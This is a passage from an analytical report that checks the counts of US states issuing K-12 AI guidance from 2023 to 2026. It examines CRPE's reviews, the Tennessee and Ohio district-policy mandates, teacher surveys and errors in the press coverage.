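The report also sorts the 39 states and territories into four types, from "signalers", which are just beginning, to "integrators", which are running pilots and evaluations. It puts 56 per cent among the "condition builders", which are investing in training and infrastructure, and 22, 19 and 11 per cent in the other three. No whole number of states out of 39 gives 22, 19 or 11 per cent. Counts of 20, 8, 7 and 4 add up to 39 and give all four published percentages when divided by 36, so CRPE probably used the wrong total. If so, the condition builders make up 51 per cent and are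 still the largest group.

Harrison and colleagues ended with four recommendations. States should agree on a vision and on who is responsible for what, gather evidence on which AI tools work and for whom, and invest in training over the long term. A small number of well-supported agencies should also test new ways of working, with faster updates to guidance and more learning shared among districts. Training and measurement were also on the August 2023 list. The call for speed has softened, and they say that a clear strategy does not mean "moving faster than evidence allows". They also warn states not to rely on static guidance documents, which made up most of what CRPE counted in 2023.

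The equity argument has changed less. CRPE writes that "state inaction is not neutral" and that poorly resourced districts will fall behind without help. It bases this mainly on the worries of the officials it interviewed and the plausible point that richer districts can hire consultants and negotiate with vendors. Three years after the first review, the claim still lacks a comparison between districts that had state support and similar districts that did not.

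The report also describes how an outside organisation can write common guidance for a state's districts so that the education department doesn't have to, an option the 2023 argument left out. Colorado's department had said it would wait for instructions, but in 2024 a non-profit, the Colorado Education Initiative, published guidance with the department's advice and endorsement. A university institute did the same in Arizona.

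### Mandates in Tennessee and Ohio

Tennessee was the first of the two to make district policies compulsory. Its law took effect on 11 March 2024 and requires every local school board and charter school to adopt a policy on how students, teachers and staff use AI for teaching and assignments. By 1 July each year, boards must send the state their policy and a description of how they will enforce it, according to AGORA's *Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)* (2024). The first deadline was less than four months after the law took effect, and Tennessee Firefly's *AI policies are still a work in progress* (2024) reported that many districts were still finishing their policies in mid-June.

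Ohio gave its districts longer. A 2025 budget law required the education department to write a model policy by the end of that year and districts to adopt a policy by 1 July 2026, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*. The department released the model on 30 December, and districts could adopt it or write their own. The title of WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026) is therefore wrong by two years. CRPE's staff have also misstated the districts' deadline, giving it as 31 July 2026 in the March brief and as December 2025 in the NASBE article.

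Neither law specifies what districts' policies must say. A Tennessee board could permit AI widely or forbid it for assignments and comply either way. Under Tennessee's law, universities that miss their deadline must appear before a legislative committee, but school boards face no such consequence. Haq (2026) reports in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* that each district is carrying out the requirement in its own way. Because these mandates require districts to adopt a policy but let them decide what it says, they are easier to reconcile with local control than the word "mandate" suggests, but they do little to reduce the divergence that worried CRPE.

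The Education Commission of the States lists later laws in Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia that also require districts to have AI policies. Virginia's, passed in 2026, goes furthest. It requires school boards to adopt and enforce policies consistent with the state's guidance, which comes close to making the guidance binding. These laws also weaken the complaint about legal authority, because a legislature can often order districts to act even if a department cannot.

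### What reaches teachers

A 2026 Gallup survey suggests that little of this activity had reached classrooms as written rules. Malek Ash and Senseman (2026) report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that 18 per cent of the 2,069 public school teachers surveyed in February and March said they had received formal guidance on AI. Another 48 per cent had received only informal guidance, such as conversations or shared norms, and 34 per cent had received none. Gallup conducted the study with the Walton Family Foundation, which also helped to pay for CRPE's September report.

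Gallup's figure covers only guidance on ten of teachers' own tasks, such as grading and preparing lessons, so a school with a detailed policy on students' use of chatbots might still count as having no formal guidance. Surveys with broader questions give higher numbers. In one that the NASBE article cites, 45 per cent of principals said their school or district had provided some AI policy or guidance. A survey described in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) found that about half of teachers had received some training or information about AI from someone at their school.

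Even so, 18 per cent is low for a country where 35 states and territories had already published guidance. It weakens the case for leaving AI to districts, because many districts have evidently told their teachers little. It also weakens the case for CRPE's original request, because publishing state advice was clearly not enough to get written guidance to most teachers. Mandates might work better. Ohio's deadline fell after the survey, but Tennessee's policies should have been in force for well over a year by then. Malek Ash and Senseman do not break the results down by state, so it is unknown whether teachers in Tennessee were more likely to have received formal guidance.

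## How the counts were cited, and how they held up

Until mid-January 2024, journalists repeated CRPE's October 2023 finding that only California and Oregon had published guidance, though by then it was no longer true. Later counts by other organisations show that the number of states with guidance rose quickly after March 2024. Their current totals differ, mainly because the organisations define guidance differently. CRPE's list of states developing guidance was a poor predictor of which education departments would have it nearly three years later.

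### "Only two states"

The October review's title put the number of states "offering guidance" at 13, but this had little effect on the coverage. Government Technology, K-12 Dive, Education Week and Axios all reported two, so their reporters had evidently read past the title.

The press coverage introduced small errors. Government Technology's article, published the same day as the review, dated both states' guidance to before the start of the school year but also dated California's to September, when classes had begun in much of the country. *Schools Desperately Need Guidance on AI. Who Will Step Up?* (Klein, 2023), published in Education Week the next day, reported that "17 states and the District of Columbia" had not replied. Added to the 2, 11 and 21 states in the other groups, that makes 52 departments, one more than CRPE had asked.

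Klein may have taken the extra department from an earlier version of CRPE's text that listed Washington, D.C., separately. She quotes CRPE as warning of "more haphazard, divergent, and inequitable impacts", but CRPE's page now has "more reactive, divergent, and potentially inequitable impacts", so CRPE seems to have revised the text around the time of publication.

K-12 Dive reported the figures correctly. CRPE had claimed without support that most states had no plans for the 2023–24 school year. K-12 Dive improved on this by forecasting that most were unlikely to issue guidance that year, which was correct, since fewer than half had guidance even by September 2024.

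Axios ran a national story on 6 November and a Portland version the next day, then used the same figures in three more local editions in January. Axios' *How California schools can bring AI into classrooms* (2024) appeared in San Diego on 3 January, when the count of two states was still correct. Axios' *How San Francisco schools are bringing AI into classrooms* called California "just one of two states" on 8 January. West Virginia became the third that week, as Klein reported on 11 January.

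Axios' *How Ohio is preparing for AI in K-12 education* (2024), published in Columbus on 18 January, described CRPE's 11-week-old review as "a new report", though it added that CRPE had asked the states at the start of the school year. Six days later, Klein counted at least five states. CRPE had labelled its map September 2023, so it could hardly have prevented the review from being described as new.

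A column in Government Technology misattributed CRPE's finding about California and Oregon to the Center for Digital Education.

### What people used the reviews to show

Klein used the October count mainly as evidence of a gap between what schools wanted and what states provided. To show what schools wanted, she wrote in her January article on West Virginia that 55 per cent of respondents to an EdWeek Research Center survey had seen an increased need for AI guidance or policy. But in September 2023 she had reported the same percentage, in nearly the same words, from a survey by the State Educational Technology Directors Association (SETDA).

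The January attribution is probably a mistake. If so, the respondents were state officials describing other people's interest, which is weaker evidence of need than educators' answers about themselves.

Klein (2024) also cited the October review in *These State Lawmakers Want All School Districts to Craft AI Policies*, which covered the Tennessee bill that became the first mandate. She wrote that Iowa, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming had declined to issue guidance "because of their rules on local control". CRPE had reported only that the four states deferred to districts or pointed to local accountability policies. It had not found a rule that stopped any of them from giving advice, and three of the four have since done so.

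Dusseault told Klein for the same article that districts could get help from "trusted nonprofits" instead of their state education department. This was a softer position than CRPE's in October, when it wrote that states "must" act. Outside organisations did later write the guidance in Colorado and Arizona.

Memon and colleagues cite CRPE's work for the early history of state guidance, not for its totals. They cite the March 2024 review, which they misdate to 2025, when naming Oregon, North Carolina and Washington among the first states to publish. The review shows that the three states were early but does not include the months that Memon and colleagues give for them. They also cite K-12 Dive's article on the October review for the date of California's guidance, September 2023, but the article does not include a publication date for that guidance.

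CRPE's own staff have also described the March review loosely. Harrison and Dusseault call it an analysis of guidance "issued by two states at that time", which sounds as if only two states had issued guidance, rather than five.

People writing for lawmakers in 2025 and 2026 needed newer figures. McCann (2025) counted at least 28 states in *How States Are Responding to the Rise of AI in Education*, a post for the Education Commission of the States. *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* (2026), a May briefing from the New Mexico Legislature, gives "more than 35". Klein's article on Tennessee does not suggest that CRPE's figures influenced the bill's sponsors. One sponsor said he simply wanted districts to have a policy and "get control of AI".

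### SETDA's percentages

Klein wrote in November 2023 that CRPE's findings "jibe with" SETDA's, but the two organisations had measured different things. SETDA, which represents the state officials in charge of educational technology, surveyed 104 people. According to its *New Report* (2023), 2 per cent of them, or two people, said their states had "active AI initiatives", and both could have worked for the same state.

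Whiteboard Advisors, SETDA's partner in the research, dates the survey to April and May 2023, while Klein dates it to May and June. Either way, the survey ended before any state had published guidance. CRPE asked departments several months later and found that 13 of 51, or 25 per cent, had published guidance or were developing it, a result that agrees with the survey's only in being low.

SETDA repeated the survey, but the results were confusing. Klein (2024), in *'A Solid Start'*, reported that 59 per cent of more than 80 respondents said their state had written AI guidance. A year later Klein (2025), in *We're Entering a New Phase of AI in Schools*, put the figure at 40 per cent of more than 75 respondents. She called this a considerable increase on the 2 per cent of 2023 and did not mention the 59 per cent reported in 2024. She also described the 2 per cent as officials whose state had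 "released AI guidance", which cannot be right, because no state had released any by spring 2023.

The number of states with guidance rose between 2024 and 2025, but SETDA's survey percentages, read as a trend, would mean that many states withdrew theirs. The percentages more likely fell because different people answered each year, with several from some states and none from others. The surveys are useful for learning what officials worry about, but not for counting how many states have guidance.

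### Five states or seven?

Digital Promise, an education non-profit, counted seven states with guidance in late February 2024, while CRPE's March review counted five. The two extra states were Ohio and Virginia. K-12 Dive reported both counts in one article without mentioning the difference.

In both Ohio and Virginia, the guidance came from outside the education department. Ohio's *AI Toolkit* was a project of InnovateOhio, an office associated with the state's lieutenant governor, Jon Husted. For Virginia, a list of state guidance by the education policy group ExcelinEd (2024) links to guidelines on the web pages of the state's Secretary of Education, a member of the governor's cabinet. Digital Promise evidently counted guidance for schools from any part of a state's government, while CRPE apparently counted only guidance from education departments.

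In January, a spokesperson for Ohio's education department told Axios that there was "no set date" for guidance. Anyone relying on that answer would have left Ohio off the list, but its schools had a state toolkit by the end of February.

Digital Promise's definition is better for finding out whether districts have anything to read, and CRPE's for finding out whether the departments have acted.

The two organisations also drew different lessons from much the same documents. CRPE emphasised fragmentation, while Digital Promise's researchers, quoted by the California School Boards Association (CSBA), wrote that the documents "vary considerably and yet all respond to a common need".

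### The count after March 2024

CRPE published no national count after March 2024, so later figures come from other sources. Pat Yongpradit, a leader of TeachAI, gave Klein the figure for September 2024. Memon and colleagues started from Ballotpedia's running list, *AI guidance issued by state departments of education*, then checked each state's website. The Texas AI in Education Task Force (2026), a coalition that wants Texas to act, implies the highest figure by calling Texas one of only five states without formal guidance. Playlab publishes an online directory of state guidance and policies.

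| Date | States with guidance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 23 | Yongpradit, in Klein |
| April 2025 | At least 28 | McCann |
| August 2025 | 27 | Ballotpedia |
| January 2026 | 34 and Puerto Rico | Boser and Hensley |
| May 2026 | More than 35 | New Mexico Legislature |
| June 2026 | 45 (implied) | Texas AI in Education Task Force |
| August 2026 | 35 and Puerto Rico | Memon and colleagues |
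| September 2026 | 40 and Puerto Rico | Playlab |

The fastest growth came in the six months after CRPE's last count, when the total rose from five or seven to 23. The documents' dates support this. Memon and colleagues date the latest versions of the guidance in Alabama, Delaware, Hawaii, Louisiana and Minnesota to between May and August 2024, and neither CRPE nor Digital Promise had listed any of those states a few months earlier. Legislation explains little of the growth, since in SETDA's 2024 survey, only 4 per cent of respondents whose states had guidance said that a law had required it.

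Small differences between the counts mean little. Ballotpedia's count of 27 is lower than McCann's from four months earlier, but its list was probably incomplete, since Ballotpedia asks readers to report any guidance it has missed.

The counts from the summer of 2026 range from 35 to 45, which is too wide a spread for that explanation. Part of the difference comes from what each source includes. Playlab counts "official guidance or policy frameworks", whereas Memon and colleagues looked for guidance from education departments. Their list omits Tennessee, Arkansas and Idaho, even though all three require districts to have AI policies. It also omits Arizona, where a university institute publishes the guidance. Adding those four would raise their count to 39, close to Playlab's 40. The Texas figure is harder to explain, and the task force had a reason to make its state look as if it were behind.

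Even the list of 35 does not follow a strict rule. Memon and colleagues leave out Arizona's document but include Colorado's, although Harrison and colleagues report that outside bodies published both and that the education departments endorse both. Ballotpedia's extracts show that a state council on educational technology presented Delaware's guidance and that a commission wrote at least part of Connecticut's.

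### Did the October 2023 categories predict anything?

If CRPE's category of states developing guidance was informative, the 11 departments in it should be more likely to have guidance now than the others that had none in October 2023.

The 11 states that were working on guidance in October 2023 were no more likely to appear on the August 2026 list of Memon and colleagues than those that had no plans or did not reply. Six of the 11 (55 per cent) are on the list: Connecticut, Maine, Mississippi, Ohio, Virginia and Washington. Arizona, Nebraska, New York, Pennsylvania and Vermont are not. Of the 38 departments that had no plans or did not reply, 27 (71 per cent) are on the list.

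Two doubtful classifications affect the result. Harrison and Dusseault treat Arizona as having issued guidance since May 2024, and CRPE described North Carolina as developing guidance but apparently left it out of the 11.

| Classification | Developing guidance in October 2023 | Other departments |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 of 11 (55%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Arizona's guidance included | 7 of 11 (64%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
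| North Carolina moved to "developing" | 7 of 12 (58%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |
| Both changes | 8 of 12 (67%) | 26 of 37 (70%) |

With both changes the gap almost disappears, and even without them it could easily be due to chance. If the category made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 6 of 11 against 27 of 38 would have a probability of 0.47 under Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small tables. The counts therefore don't show that telling CRPE about work in progress made a state less likely to finish it.

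Eleven states are also too few to have shown much in the other direction. Even if all 11 had published guidance, the difference from 71 per cent would have been only borderline statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05). The comparison shows that "developing" did not reliably mean "will publish", but it cannot rule out that these states were moderately more likely to publish.

The category may have been better at identifying states that would act soon. On Digital Promise's list from February 2024, three of the 11 had guidance (Ohio, Virginia and Washington), compared with two of the other 38 (North Carolina and West Virginia). A gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. But the result depends on Digital Promise's definition, since by CRPE's own count only Washington had moved out of the category by March.

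Maine told CRPE that it would publish its guidance in October 2023, but according to Ballotpedia the guidance came out 16 months late, on 20 February 2025.

The "no plans for the foreseeable future" category was no more reliable. CRPE did not publish the full list of 21 states in that group, but its text identifies seven fairly clearly: Colorado, Illinois, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming. All except Iowa and Kansas are now on Memon and colleagues' list. In Colorado, Illinois and Montana, "no plans" had partly meant that the department was waiting for someone else.
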